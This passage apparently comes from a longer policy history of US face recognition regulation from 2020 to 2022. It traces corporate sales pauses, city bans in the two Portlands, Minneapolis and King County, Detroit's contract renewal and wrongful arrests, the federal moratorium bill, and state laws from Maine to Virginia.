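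### The companies' sales pauses

Within three days in June 2020, three of the largest technology companies withdrew from selling face recognition to the police. IBM told Congress on June 8 that it was leaving the face recognition business. Amazon announced on June 10 that it would stop police use of Rekognition, the program the ACLU had tested on members of Congress in 2018, for one year. Microsoft said on June 11 that it would not sell to police departments until Congress passed a national law.

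These announcements helped campaigners, who could now point out that even the manufacturers had doubts, but they made less difference to police work. Microsoft said it had not been selling face recognition to American police departments, and most departments bought from specialist firms that did not pause. Detroit's supplier was DataWorks Plus, a small company in South Carolina. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs copied from websites and social media, had more than 600 police agencies as users, according to Ratsimbazafy in *Maine's Landmark Facial Recognition Law*.

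The pauses were also compatible with the companies' interests, and neither company had endorsed a ban. Amazon's pause had an end date, although the company extended it indefinitely in 2021. A permissive law could meet Microsoft's condition as easily as a strict one, and the company had been asking Congress for regulation since 2018.

### Portland, Oregon, and the ban on private use

Portland, Oregon, passed two ordinances on September 9, 2020, after more than three months of nightly protests. One barred city bureaus, including the police, from acquiring or using face recognition and took effect immediately. The other, which took effect on January 1, 2021, made Portland the first American city to bar private companies from using it in places of public accommodation, such as shops, hotels and restaurants.

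The private ban does not cover homes, private clubs or workplaces closed to the public. It also allows people to unlock their own phones with their faces, social media apps to detect faces automatically, and any use that another law requires. Anyone harmed by a company's violation can sue for the damage or for $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater.

Most cities did not extend their bans to businesses because a council can order its own departments to stop using a tool, but a rule for shops must be enforced against thousands of owners. Portland left enforcement to private lawsuits, so the city needed no inspectors. It also faced more political opposition. Jacksons, a convenience store chain, was already using face recognition to control the doors of some of its Portland shops. Amazon, which had just stopped selling the technology to police, lobbied the council over the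 ordinance, and business groups asked for exemptions.

Portland's ban on private use also strengthens its limit on police. In a city that restricts only its own departments, a shop can scan its customers, identify a shoplifter and send the result to detectives who are forbidden to run the search themselves. Boston's ordinance permits this if police did not ask for the match. Portland's ban reduces the number of such matches by barring shops from using face recognition on their customers.

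Neither ordinance could bind federal agents. The Department of Homeland Security had sent officers to guard Portland's federal courthouse that July, and they clashed with demonstrators for weeks. The city could bar its own police from identifying protesters by face, but it could not bar these officers from doing so.

The broader law also creates more opponents. A police department that doesn't use face recognition loses little when a council bans it, but a retailer or bank may want the technology and belong to a trade association with lobbyists in the state capital. Businesses are therefore more likely to ask the legislature to override a ban on private use. Such a ban may also appeal less to small-government conservatives, since it restricts property owners as well as the state.

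### Portland, Maine, and the ballot measure

The council in Portland, Maine, a city of about 68,000, banned face recognition by city employees in August 2020. A left-wing campaign called People First Portland had meanwhile put a stronger version on the November ballot, along with measures on rent control and the minimum wage. Voters approved the stronger ban by a wide margin. The ACLU of Maine worked on both the ordinance and the ballot measure.

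Portland's ban was harder to undo than one passed by a city council, because for five years the council could not amend a voter-initiated measure without going back to the voters. That protected the ban through late 2025, while crime rose in many cities and several other governments weakened their restrictions. The vote was also the only direct test of public opinion among the five bans, but it took place in a liberal city and is weak evidence of how voters elsewhere would have chosen.

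The other change gave people a reason to sue. As Ratsimbazafy explains, anyone Portland unlawfully subjects to face recognition can claim damages. San Francisco and Boston offer only court orders and legal fees. But people can claim damages only if they find out about the search, and those whom police search for but never charge usually do not. Portland's remedy would be stronger if the city also had to notify them.

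The measure covers only city government, so it does not restrict other agencies' use of face recognition on residents. In 2021 Maine's legislature extended restrictions to police across the state, with exceptions for serious crimes.

### Minneapolis and King County

Minneapolis, where Floyd had died, passed its ban on February 12, 2021, by 13 to 0. Unlike Boston's police, officers there had used face recognition, including Clearview AI. The department was in a weak position to defend the practice because nine of the thirteen council members had pledged in June 2020 to dismantle the department, and residents had spent months debating what should replace it. The ban did not apply to the Hennepin County sheriff, whose territory includes Minneapolis and who runs his own face recognition system.

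King County, which contains Seattle and the headquarters of Amazon and Microsoft, avoided that gap at the county level by including its sheriff's office in its ban. The ban, sponsored by Jeanne Kohl-Welles, a Democrat, does not apply to the Seattle police, who answer to the city.

The King County vote offers a little evidence that the parties can cooperate on a ban. The county's council members run without party labels, but several were Republicans, and none voted against it. The San Francisco and Boston councils had no Republicans. The evidence is limited because the sheriff's office was not relying on the technology, so the Republicans gave up nothing by agreeing. Still, the county includes suburbs and farmland, and it passed much the same text as a city where Democrats hold every seat.

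### Why Detroit renewed its contract

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The case began with the theft of watches from a Shinola store in 2018. Detectives sent the Michigan State Police a blurry frame from the store's camera, and a face recognition search returned Williams's driver's license photograph among its candidates. Courthouse News reports that Williams was leaving work in a town 40 minutes away at the time of the theft. The witness who later picked him from a lineup worked for the store's security contractor and had only seen the thief on video.

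The arrest became the best-known example cited in arguments for banning police face recognition. Yet on September 29, 2020, three months after the arrest made national news, Detroit's city council voted 6 to 3 to extend the police contract with DataWorks Plus for two years, at a cost of about $220,000. By then reporters had also identified a second Black man, Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search.

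The opponents included the ACLU of Michigan, the Detroit Community Technology Project and Black Youth Project 100. They were organized and experienced, and had fought the system since 2019, but they faced several obstacles.

Detroit already had a working face recognition system, having bought the software in 2017 for about $1 million. It complemented Project Green Light, under which hundreds of gas stations, restaurants and shops pay for cameras that send live video to police headquarters. Business owners who had paid for cameras, and residents who felt safer near them, had an interest in keeping the program. Boston's commissioner could support a ban without losing anything, but Detroit's chief would have had to give up a tool that his detectives used every week. Killings were also rising in Detroit in 2020, as in most large cities.

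The police had also accepted limits on face recognition under a policy that the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian oversight body, adopted in September 2019. It restricted searches to violent crimes and home invasions, banned live face recognition and forbade using the technology for immigration enforcement. Chief James Craig, who was Black, like most of the city's residents, could say that the search that led to Williams predated the policy and that careless detectives were to blame. In June 2020 he argued for human review by saying that the software would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if police relied on it alone. The policy offered council members who wanted to control crime and prevent errors a way to do both without rejecting the contract.

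The form of the vote also made it harder for opponents to win. They were asking the council to refuse a contract rather than pass a ban it could amend, and refusal would not have ended police use. Detroit officers could have kept sending photographs to the Michigan State Police, which had run the search in the Williams case. In 2019, opponents had also tried the state legislature, where Peter Lucido, a Republican senator, introduced a bill to forbid police use and Isaac Robinson, a Detroit Democrat in the House, proposed a five-year moratorium. Neither passed. A bipartisan alliance there might have restricted the state police, which a city council could not do.

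Pandey and Saxena (2026) offer another explanation in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. They compared how officials recorded residents' input in 22 documents from three public programs, including Detroit's cameras and Oakland's surveillance approval ordinance. They argue that agencies can easily record attendance and comments on details but have no category for the demand that they not use a system at all, so that demand disappears from the record. Detroit is their example of a thorough public process that changed nothing. They quote the Detroit organizer Tawana Petty, who said she was "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning.

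Pandey and Saxena's account fits the 2019 policy, in which the police accepted limits and kept the software. But official documents cannot show why six council members voted yes, and members who understood the objections may still have thought the tool worth keeping. Oakland, which Pandey and Saxena describe as a partial escape, also had a law requiring approval before police bought surveillance technology, whereas Detroit's opponents were trying to remove equipment police had used for three years. Detroit passed its own surveillance approval ordinance in 2021, after the renewal.

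Minneapolis police, like Detroit's, had used face recognition, but the council banned it anyway, so police use alone does not seem to explain the outcomes. The difference seems to have been how much trust each department still had. Nearly every Detroit council member was a Democrat, so the 6–3 vote shows that civil libertarians could not count on Democrats once a police department had a reason to fight a ban.

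#### The Williams settlement

Williams and the ACLU sued Detroit in 2021 and settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years.

The lineup rules address the error that put Williams in jail by requiring independent evidence before police show a suspect's photo to a witness. Police must also train officers in the technology's risks before the officers use it, and must tell defendants when they used it and how. Detroit agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which police had obtained an arrest warrant after a face recognition search. Laperruque contrasts these terms with the weaker sole-basis rules of seven states, and cites a New York officer who showed a witness only the photo the software had matched and asked for confirmation.

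Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. A face recognition search had produced her photograph, and the victim then picked it from a lineup. Corroboration would probably have helped her. The 2019 policy had been in force for more than three years and did not prevent her arrest.

The lawsuit's settlement gave opponents part of what they had failed to win from the council. It did not need a council majority, and the police cannot withdraw from it while it lasts. But it addresses only errors and does nothing for people who objected to being watched. Detroit police may still search for anyone as long as they follow their policy. The court's power to enforce the settlement is due to end in 2028, after which any protection will again depend on the police and the council.

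### The federal moratorium bill

On June 25, 2020, the day after Boston's vote, Democrats in Congress announced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. In *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation* (2020), the office of Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts linked the bill to the companies' pauses.

The bill would stop federal agencies from using face recognition and similar technologies, such as voice recognition. Despite its title, it is in practice a ban, because it has no end date and only another act of Congress could lift it. Congress cannot order local police to stop using these technologies, so the bill uses funding instead. State and local police would have to adopt similar bans to receive grants from the Byrne program, a main source of federal money for local policing, according to Common Dreams' *Congress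 Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020).

Later versions of the bill widened the condition to other federal grants. They would also let people sue over unlawful use, keep the resulting information out of court, and leave states and cities free to pass their own laws. The bill would set a federal minimum, so Boston or Portland could keep stricter rules.

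Its sponsors have reintroduced it three times. These are the members whom the sponsors named when they announced each version.

| Year | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Markey, Merkley | Clarke, Jayapal, Pressley, Tlaib |
| 2021 | Markey, Merkley, Sanders, Warren, Wyden | Jayapal, Pressley, Tlaib |
| 2023 | Markey, Merkley, Sanders, Warren, Wyden | Jayapal, Pressley, Tlaib, Blumenauer, Bowman, Bush, Casar, Espaillat, Lee, Norton, Schakowsky |
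| 2026 | Markey, Merkley, Warren, Wyden | Jayapal, Pressley, Tlaib, Casar, Chu, McGovern, Norton, Ramirez, Schakowsky |

The sponsors of the bill to curb federal use of facial recognition have all been Democrats except Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who votes with them. They announced the latest version on September 25, 2026, in a release from Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington that Targeted News Service carried. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that they now justify the bill partly by citing a face recognition app on immigration agents' phones.

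No Republicans have backed the bill, though some want limits on face recognition. Jim Jordan had called for a pause in 2019, and Mike Lee had cosponsored a warrant bill. But the moratorium goes much further. Jordan wanted elected lawmakers to have a say over the FBI's searches, and this bill would forbid them outright. Its grant condition uses federal money to steer state and local police, which small-government conservatives tend to oppose whatever the subject. The sponsors' case rests mainly on racial injustice. Representative Rashida Tlaib, whose district includes part of Detroit, called the technology racist when announcing the bill. The outright ban, the grant condition and the focus on racial injustice each hold the existing supporters together but make it harder to add new ones.

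The supporters do not fully agree either. *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation* (2023), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, quotes four of the endorsing groups. One of them, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted a pause until the government had evaluated the technology and written strict rules. Another, EFF, said government use would be harmful even under strict rules or "if the technology was 100% accurate". The bill satisfies both groups for now because only Congress could lift its ban, which postpones the question of whether any set of rules would be good enough.

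Republican opposition cannot fully explain the bill's failure, because the 2021 version did not reach a vote in either chamber even though Democrats held the House, the Senate and the White House in 2021 and 2022. Many Democrats represent places that are more like Detroit than Boston, in that their police use face recognition and want to keep it. The bill has never had more than 16 named sponsors among the 535 members of Congress and the few nonvoting delegates. The same small group has kept returning to it for six years, but has neither needed nor won the votes that would force it to compromise. The 2026 version will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

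## 2020 to 2021: State legislatures pass limits with votes from both parties

No Republican sponsored the federal moratorium bill, but several state legislatures limited police face recognition in 2020 and 2021, some with votes from both parties. State laws reach further than city bans because they bind sheriffs and state police, and because states hold the driver's license photographs that many searches rely on. Those photographs became a political issue in July 2019, when Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology released records showing that immigration agents had asked Utah, Vermont and Washington to search them. By mid-2021 all three states had passed limits, as had Massachusetts and Maine. Virginia also passed a ban, which lasted only a year.

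### Maine's LD 1585

Maine's law grew out of Portland's ban. Grayson Lookner, a progressive Democrat who represented part of the city in the state House, credited the council's ordinance and the ballot measure that strengthened it, according to News Center Maine's *Maine could limit use of facial recognition technology by law enforcement*. He introduced LD 1585 in April 2021 as a ban on nearly all government use of face recognition. The original text, the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Increase Privacy and Security by Prohibiting the Use of Facial Surveillance* (2021), lists six Democrats, two independents and no Republicans as cosponsors.

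The Maine State Police had less to lose from limits on face recognition than Detroit's police did, because they had no software of their own and asked other states to run searches. In early 2020, the public safety commissioner acknowledged for the first time that they used face recognition in some investigations, according to the Press Herald, Portland's daily newspaper.

A legislative committee held a hearing on May 12. Lookner, the ACLU of Maine, the State Police and the Department of Public Safety then negotiated a compromise, according to the ACLU of Maine. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to H.P. 1174, L.D. 1585* (2021) replaced the whole bill and changed "Prohibiting" in its title to "Regulating".

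| Issue | Lookner's bill in April | The law |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Officials may not obtain, keep, access or use face recognition | The same, and they may not request a search outside the exceptions |
| Police searches | None | For serious crimes, and to identify dead, missing or endangered people |
| Standard for a search | None, because police could not search | Probable cause, without a judge's approval |
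| Who runs searches | Nobody | The Bureau of Motor Vehicles, the FBI or another state's license agency |
| Evidence from illegal use | Inadmissible, along with anything police found because of it | Inadmissible, but the rule no longer mentions evidence that police found because of it |
| Right to sue | Anyone may seek a court order | Anyone "injured or aggrieved" may seek a court order |
| Discipline for violations | Mandatory | Optional |

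Maine's general prohibition still applies to all uses except these searches, so state and local agencies may not scan crowds, and police departments may not buy their own software or use Clearview AI.

The compromise also partly closed a gap in the original bill. Lookner's draft did not bar officials from requesting a search, and it would have let police use evidence about a specific crime even if face recognition had produced it. The State Police could have argued that the draft let them keep asking other states for matches. The law forbids requests outside the exceptions, although it still appears to let police use a match that another agency sends without being asked.

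The ACLU's largest concession was the serious-crime exception. News reports and the ACLU's press release described it as covering the gravest offenses, such as murder and rape, but it also covers any other crime punishable by a year or more in prison and some lesser offenses, including assaults and violations of protection orders. Theft of more than $1,000 carries up to five years in prison in Maine, so the exception would have allowed a face recognition search in the Williams case, which involved $3,800 worth of watches.

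Police must have probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in the image committed the crime. This requirement, like a warrant rule, does little to limit searches for thieves and robbers caught on camera. Lookner's draft had no sole-basis rule because it allowed no searches. The negotiators added one.

The police gave up any chance of running searches themselves, and in return detectives got a formal way to request searches of Maine drivers' photographs. They must send those requests to the Bureau of Motor Vehicles and send requests to the FBI or other states through the State Police, except in an emergency. Both agencies must log the requests, including the offense and the race and sex of the person under investigation, and the logs are public records. The secretary of state, who oversees the bureau, had told the committee that no other agency could access its system, which staff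 used to catch license fraud (Bellows, in *Testimony In Support by Shenna Bellows, Secretary of State*). The law leaves the system with the bureau.

Neither version of the right to sue offered damages or legal fees, so a person whom police searched for illegally had more to gain from Portland's ordinance. The state law does not forbid stricter local rules, so the city's ban could continue.

#### A coalition or a settlement?

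Sixteen people submitted testimony for the May hearing, and none represented a conservative or libertarian group. The organizations in favor included the ACLU, a legal aid group for immigrants and two LGBTQ rights groups. Shenna Bellows, the secretary of state and a former head of the ACLU of Maine, supported the bill but asked for an exception for license fraud.

The ACLU asked for more than the sponsor was prepared to insist on. In *Testimony of Michael Kebede, Esq*, Kebede (2021) urged the committee to cover "policing entities" as well as schools and parks departments, and warned that police would use even perfectly accurate software unfairly against poor and minority communities. In *Testimony of Representative Grayson Lookner introducing LD 1585*, Lookner (2021) cited the Fourth Amendment and the arrest of Robert Williams. But he also signaled to the State Police that he would bargain,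 by saying that "in limited, focused use" the technology had a place in catching criminals.

The State Police testified neither for nor against the bill. Major Brian Scott said lawmakers could balance privacy against the technology's value in investigations, according to the Press Herald. A deal was possible because the two sides wanted different things. Kebede's testimony focused on the government tracking people through their daily lives, while the State Police wanted to identify suspects after a crime. The ACLU got its ban on tracking, the State Police kept their searches, and the Department of Public Safety endorsed the result.

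In testimony for the Maine Sheriffs' Association, Carroll (2021), the sheriff of Knox County, said the state's sheriffs unanimously opposed the bill, although the only such technology they used was iris scanning to identify jail inmates. The negotiators exempted iris scans, but the association still objected because it expected the software to improve. Shawn Gillen, the sheriff of Aroostook County, argued that lawmakers should wait because the software was "just not there", according to Maine Public's *Legislative Committee Backs Proposed Limits On Maine Agencies Using Facial Recognition Software* (2021). Campaigners usually cited the software's flaws as a reason to act sooner.

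The committee approved the compromise 9 to 0 on May 24, with members of both parties in favor. The House and Senate passed it unanimously on June 16 and 17, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, and it became law without the signature of Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat. Legislators may have been less enthusiastic than the unanimous votes suggest, because bills with a unanimous committee report ordinarily pass the Maine House on a consent calendar, without debate or a recorded vote. Democrats also controlled both chambers, so the bill could have passed without Republican votes.

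Still, the Republicans voted for a bill that the state's elected sheriffs opposed, which is some evidence that they wanted limits for their own reasons. That spring the same committee voted 9 to 2 to repeal a rule that let police refuse to confirm whether they used surveillance tools. The sheriffs also opposed the repeal, and two Republicans, Scott Cyrway and Shelley Rudnicki, voted against it. Neither voted against LD 1585 on the floor. The State Police's agreement may explain the difference, although two votes are weak evidence.

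Conservative groups praised the law after the bargaining was over. Linder (2021), an intern at the conservative Maine Policy Institute, credited it with "reining in unwieldy state power" in *Facial recognition ban comes as a victory for the privacy of all*, published on the think tank's website. The Tenth Amendment Center welcomed the law as an obstacle to a national face recognition network.

LD 1585 was therefore a settlement between civil libertarians and the State Police. Republicans accepted it, and some conservatives later praised it. It may last longer than an alliance of left and right would, because it put the State Police in charge of other departments' requests and so gave them a reason to keep the law.

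#### Houlton's cameras

The legislature had not amended the law as of October 2025, according to the Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance*. The law's best-documented test came in Houlton, a small town in Aroostook County. In 2022 the town spent $130,000 of federal pandemic aid on cameras whose software could find people by clothing or face. In 2024 the police chief, Tim DeLuca, told the town council that the cameras would protect municipal buildings but did not mention the search feature, according to The County's *Houlton's surveillance cameras are gone, but where is the data?* (2026).

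DeLuca confirmed it in court in early 2025 when questioned by Craig Harriman, a resident representing himself in a public records lawsuit (The County's *Houlton officials knew of facial recognition on disabled cameras*). Access logs for 2024 had 5,266 entries for searches of stored profiles, which may have been profiles of people. State Police records listed no requests from the town that year. Reporters could not establish whether anyone had matched a face, but the law forbids a town even to possess such a system.

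The town switched the cameras off, then turned them back on in July 2025 with a policy against using face recognition. Harriman and two other residents, Mark Lipscombe and Patrick Bruce, prepared to sue under the 2021 law. They drafted a settlement themselves, and in November the council agreed to remove the cameras within 60 days and delete the data (The County, *Houlton has 60 days to remove its facial-recognition surveillance system*). The cameras were down by February 2026. Harriman sued again that September, saying the town had not released all the records he requested, and the town asked the court to dismiss the case (Tomaselli 2026, *Houlton asks court to dismiss public records case over surveillance cameras*).

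The right to sue was weak, but it gave the three men enough leverage to get the cameras removed. This took them about two years, several records requests and help from a newspaper, and no state agency forced the town to comply.

### Vermont's ban and its exception

Vermont went further than Maine by forbidding police to use face recognition without the legislature's approval. In February 2020, before the George Floyd protests, Republican Thomas Burditt and Democrat Barbara Rachelson sponsored a House bill to prohibit police use, but it died in committee (LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2020)). After Floyd's murder, legislators put a moratorium into S.124, a police training bill that was a priority for the Democratic majority.

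The House passed S.124 by voice vote, according to the Vermont news site VTDigger (2020), so there is no count by party. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, signed it on October 7. It was the less controversial of two police bills that reached him that week. Police leaders had directed their objections at the other one, which restricted the use of deadly force (VTDigger, 2020).

Police soon found that the moratorium made it harder to investigate internet crimes against children. Detective Matthew Raymond, who led the state's task force on these crimes, said investigators had used face recognition for "years and years" to search seized phones and computers (VTDigger (2021)). Without it, they had to look through as many as millions of images by hand. Attorney General T.J. Donovan, a Democrat, asked for an exception, and Maxine Grad, the Democrat who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, sponsored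 it. The ACLU of Vermont, which had celebrated the ban, and the public defenders' office testified at the committee's hearings. The Senate Judiciary Committee backed the exception 5 to 0 (VTDigger (2021)), and Scott approved it on May 4, 2021, seven months after signing the ban.

The exception was easy to keep narrow because it covers investigations of child sexual exploitation, where detectives mostly wanted to search devices they had already seized. It does not let police search the state's license photographs in ordinary criminal investigations, and the rest of the ban remained in place. The same argument came up in Maine eight days later, when Graham (2021), in *Testimony of the Maine Municipal Association*, told the committee that police could not get a warrant in advance to analyze abuse images if they knew neither the victim nor the abuser. Maine's law has no warrant rule, and it allows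 searches for endangered people.

### Washington's law and Microsoft

Washington passed SB 6280, the first comprehensive state law on face recognition, in March 2020, before Floyd's death. Its sponsor, Democratic senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft, which backed the bill. Legislators had also proposed a moratorium, according to the Policing Project, a research center at New York University's law school. The final votes were 27 to 21 in the Senate and 53 to 43 in the House. The yes votes in each chamber roughly matched the number of Democrats, so the law had much narrower support than Maine's.

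An agency that wants to use face recognition must file a notice, publish a report on how it will use the software and take public comment. Supporters and critics described the rest of the law differently. According to IAPP, it prohibits ongoing surveillance, while the ACLU of Maine said in a press release that it authorized mass surveillance. Both descriptions are incomplete. Police need a warrant to track people or identify them live, except in emergencies or when they have a court order to find a missing person. They do not need a warrant for an ordinary investigative search.

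The ACLU of Washington led a coalition of civil rights, religious and community groups against the bill. They objected mainly to its overall approach, because rules for responsible use also let companies sell the technology to any agency that follows them. The national ACLU made the same argument in *Maine's Facial Recognition Law Shows Bipartisan Support for Protecting Privacy* (2021). Linder criticized Washington's law from the right on similar grounds, saying it would not prevent mass surveillance at sporting events or places of worship.

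Civil libertarians lost in Washington although Democrats controlled the legislature. In Maine, they bargained with the police, who wanted to keep one use of the software. In Washington, Microsoft wanted a lawful market for it, which was much harder to reconcile with a ban. Washington's law did not stop King County from passing a stricter ban in June 2021, a month before the state law took effect. The state law was still in force at the end of 2024.

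### Massachusetts and its governor

Massachusetts had more local bans than any other state, and its ACLU affiliate wanted a statewide moratorium. Cynthia Creem, a Democratic state senator, sponsored a bill to impose one until lawmakers wrote detailed rules. The bill would also have kept illegally obtained information out of court and let anyone sue.

Massachusetts legislators put limits on face recognition into a police reform bill in December 2020. The bill would have barred public agencies other than the Registry of Motor Vehicles from using the software, and required police to get a warrant before asking the Registry for a search. Charlie Baker, the Republican governor, refused to sign the bill with those limits, arguing that the technology had helped to solve serious crimes. Police unions were already fighting the bill, mainly over the licensing of officers and their protection from lawsuits.

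Baker had leverage because the House had passed the bill by only 92 to 67, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Democrats held about four-fifths of the seats, so dozens of them must have voted no. The legislature gave way on face recognition, and the revised bill passed 107 to 51 in the House and 31 to 9 in the Senate. Baker signed it on December 31.

Under the final law, police need a court order, which a judge can grant if the search is relevant to a criminal investigation. This is a lower standard than probable cause. The Registry, the State Police or the FBI then runs the search.

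The law's supporters have kept trying to strengthen it. In 2021 the ACLU of Massachusetts and racial justice groups testified for a bill that would require a warrant and forbid tracking people in public buildings. A special commission also studied the issue, and a bill to carry out its recommendations was pending in early 2024, according to Sherley. *Legislators, advocates again seek to tighten facial recognition tech. in Massachusetts* (Vermont Public, 2025) reports that legislators held a hearing in July 2025 on new bills to require a warrant in felony cases and let only the State Police run searches. The coalition has kept pushing for changes, as Boston's did, but it has not regained the warrant rule it lost to Baker in 2020.

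### Utah's Republican law

Utah's was the only one of the five legislatures that Republicans controlled, and they held more than three-quarters of the seats in each chamber. Daniel Thatcher, a Republican senator, sponsored SB 34 in 2021 after the disclosure that federal agents had been searching the state's license photographs. The law makes the Department of Public Safety the only state agency that may use face recognition on the state's image databases. Local police have to ask the department for a search, and it may run one only for listed purposes, such as investigating a felony or a violent crime.

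A Republican in Utah and a progressive Democrat in Maine arrived at much the same design within months of each other. In both states, one or two state agencies handle search requests, and local police may not search the license photographs directly. This arrangement suited the police agencies involved, since Utah's Department of Public Safety had already been running searches and kept that role. It also addressed Jim Jordan's objection that elected lawmakers had not approved such searches.

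But Thatcher's bill had not started as a ban, and Utah restricted police less than Maine, which generally forbade government use of face recognition. Utah's legislature later added a warrant rule on its own.

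## 2022: Virginia, New Orleans and California retreat

Massachusetts legislators dropped their warrant rule before it became law. In 2022, Virginia and New Orleans reversed bans they had already passed, and California let one expire. Virginia's reversal was the most abrupt, because 139 of its 140 legislators had voted for the ban a year earlier.

### Virginia's ban

The ban grew out of an investigation by the *Virginian-Pilot*, a Norfolk newspaper. In November 2019, the city's gang detectives signed up for a trial of Clearview AI. Over three months they used it in about 20 investigations, and the police chief, Larry Boone, said it helped them make nine arrests. The mayor and most of the city council knew nothing about it. Boone ended the trial because he thought the public should discuss the technology first. Lashrecse Aird, a Democratic delegate from Petersburg, called the secrecy unacceptable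 and introduced House Bill 2031, according to the newspaper's account, which Government Technology reprinted as *Virginia Lawmakers Vote to Restrict Police Biometric Tech*.

Aird had considered an outright ban but expected the Senate to resist it. Her bill instead let local police use face recognition if their city council or county board approved. The House passed the bill on January 21, 2021, according to *HB 2031* (2021) on Plural's site for tracking state legislation.

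Ryan McDougle, a Republican state senator, then tightened the bill so that only the state legislature could authorize local police to use face recognition. He worried about poor photographs and manipulated images, and he did not want every town to have its own rules. The bill also required any future authorization to give a police department "exclusive control" of its system. That ruled out Clearview and other commercial products, according to *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Aird called the result "a de facto ban". The Tenth Amendment Center, which had backed the ACLU's campaign for surveillance approval ordinances, welcomed the law and noted that it would let police open the data only with a warrant.

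The Senate passed the bill on February 16, five weeks after Aird introduced it (Plural). Governor Ralph Northam, a Democrat, asked for a technical correction and an exemption for airports (Governor of Virginia, *Governor Northam Acts on Budget, Remaining Bills from 2021 Special Session*, 2021). The House agreed by 99 to 1, with Matt Fariss, a Republican, voting against (The Progress-Index, 2021). The Senate's 21 Democrats and 19 Republicans agreed by 40 to 0 (LegiScan, *Roll Call*, 2021).

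The Virginia bill had the cross-party coalition that the city bans had lacked. All its sponsors were Democrats, and the senator who toughened it was a Republican. But legislators had not agreed on its purpose. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reports that several of them later said they had seen it as a temporary measure to give the legislature time to study the technology. Because the text forbade use "unless" the legislature authorized it, members who wanted a permanent ban and members who wanted a pause could both vote yes.

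The police had not agreed to anything, but the Progress-Index reported that their lobbyists put up little resistance. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) reported that the process also limited input from the companies that make the software. The bill passed with little review during the peak of the pandemic, according to *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) from the Security Industry Association, a trade group for companies that make and sell security equipment. The Virginia Sheriffs' Association did object to McDougle's amendment. Its director complained in Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology* that earlier versions had offered a local option, with public input.

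That option might have made the law last longer. Fairfax County, the state's most populous, had run more than 12,000 face recognition searches before the ban, according to Burke Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto*. Under Aird's first draft, the county could have voted to keep its system, and its legislators would have had less reason to reopen the law. Under McDougle's version, the county lost the system and could get it back only through the General Assembly.

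The ban also left out the State Police. The department denied using face recognition in early 2021 but later admitted that four troopers had used Clearview for five months before their supervisors stopped them, according to the Burke Connection. It also ran a mugshot search system from DataWorks Plus, which supplied Detroit as well. FFXnow's *Fairfax senator's bill expanding use of facial recognition technology draws mixed reactions* (2022) reports that local police could still request help from the State Police during the ban.

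### How Virginia replaced it

Republicans won the governor's office and the House in November 2021, and Aird lost her seat. But a Democrat, Senator Scott Surovell of Fairfax County, introduced SB 741, the bill to replace her law, and Jay Leftwich, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House. SB 741 passed with more difficulty than the ban had (LegiScan, *VA SB741*, 2022; LegiScan, *Votes*, 2022).

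| Date in 2022 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 15 | Senate passes SB 741 | 26 | 14 |
| February 15 | House passes Leftwich's companion bill | 71 | 29 |
| March 3 | House defeats SB 741 | 46 | 53 |
| March 9 | House passes SB 741 with amendments | 54 | 42 |
| March 10 | Senate accepts the House version | 27 | 13 |
| April 27 | Senate accepts the governor's changes | 28 | 12 |
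| April 27 | House ties on the governor's changes | 49 | 49 |
| April 27 | House accepts them on a second vote | 50 | 46 |

The ban's defenders came closest to saving it on March 3, when they defeated the bill. The House agreed the same day to reconsider, and six days later it passed a version with further amendments by Leftwich. The tie in April threatened the bill less, because Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, could still have signed the version both chambers had already passed if the House had refused his changes.

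According to the Security Industry Association, 31 Republicans and 23 Democrats in the House voted for the bill on March 9, and 11 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the Senate voted for the final version. The trade group described this as support from most members of each party. That is true of the Senate, but fewer than half of the 48 House Democrats voted yes.

The Senate held no election between the two laws, and all 27 senators who voted to replace the ban had voted for it eleven months earlier. They included Surovell and Adam Ebbin, a Democrat from Alexandria. In the House, the former Democratic speaker Eileen Filler-Corn voted for both laws, and Leftwich and fellow Republican Glenn Davis supported both. Fariss, the only delegate to oppose the ban, voted in committee to replace it, according to Plural's *Vote on SB 741* (2022).

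In March, 13 senators and 42 delegates from both parties voted to keep the ban. McDougle still thought the new rules were too loose. Todd Gilbert, the Republican speaker, and Steve Newman, a senior Republican senator, voted against the bill. Cia Price, a Black Democrat, spoke about the arrest of Robert Williams and about children in neighborhoods where police cars pass several times a day. Another Democrat, Sam Rasoul, called the technology a violation of the Fourth Amendment. In the first Senate vote, ten of the fourteen opponents were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022). Small-government conservatives and civil libertarians stayed together in Virginia, but there were too few of them to save the ban.

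#### What the new law allowed

SB 741 took effect on July 1, 2022, a year after the ban. It lets local, campus and state police use face recognition for 14 purposes, such as identifying a crime victim, a witness, an unidentified body or a person whom police reasonably suspect of a crime. Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than probable cause, and police do not need a judge's approval. They may not use face recognition to track a known person's movements in public in real time. They also may not include a match in an application for a search or arrest warrant. This is stricter than an ordinary sole-basis rule, which lets a match count as part of the evidence.

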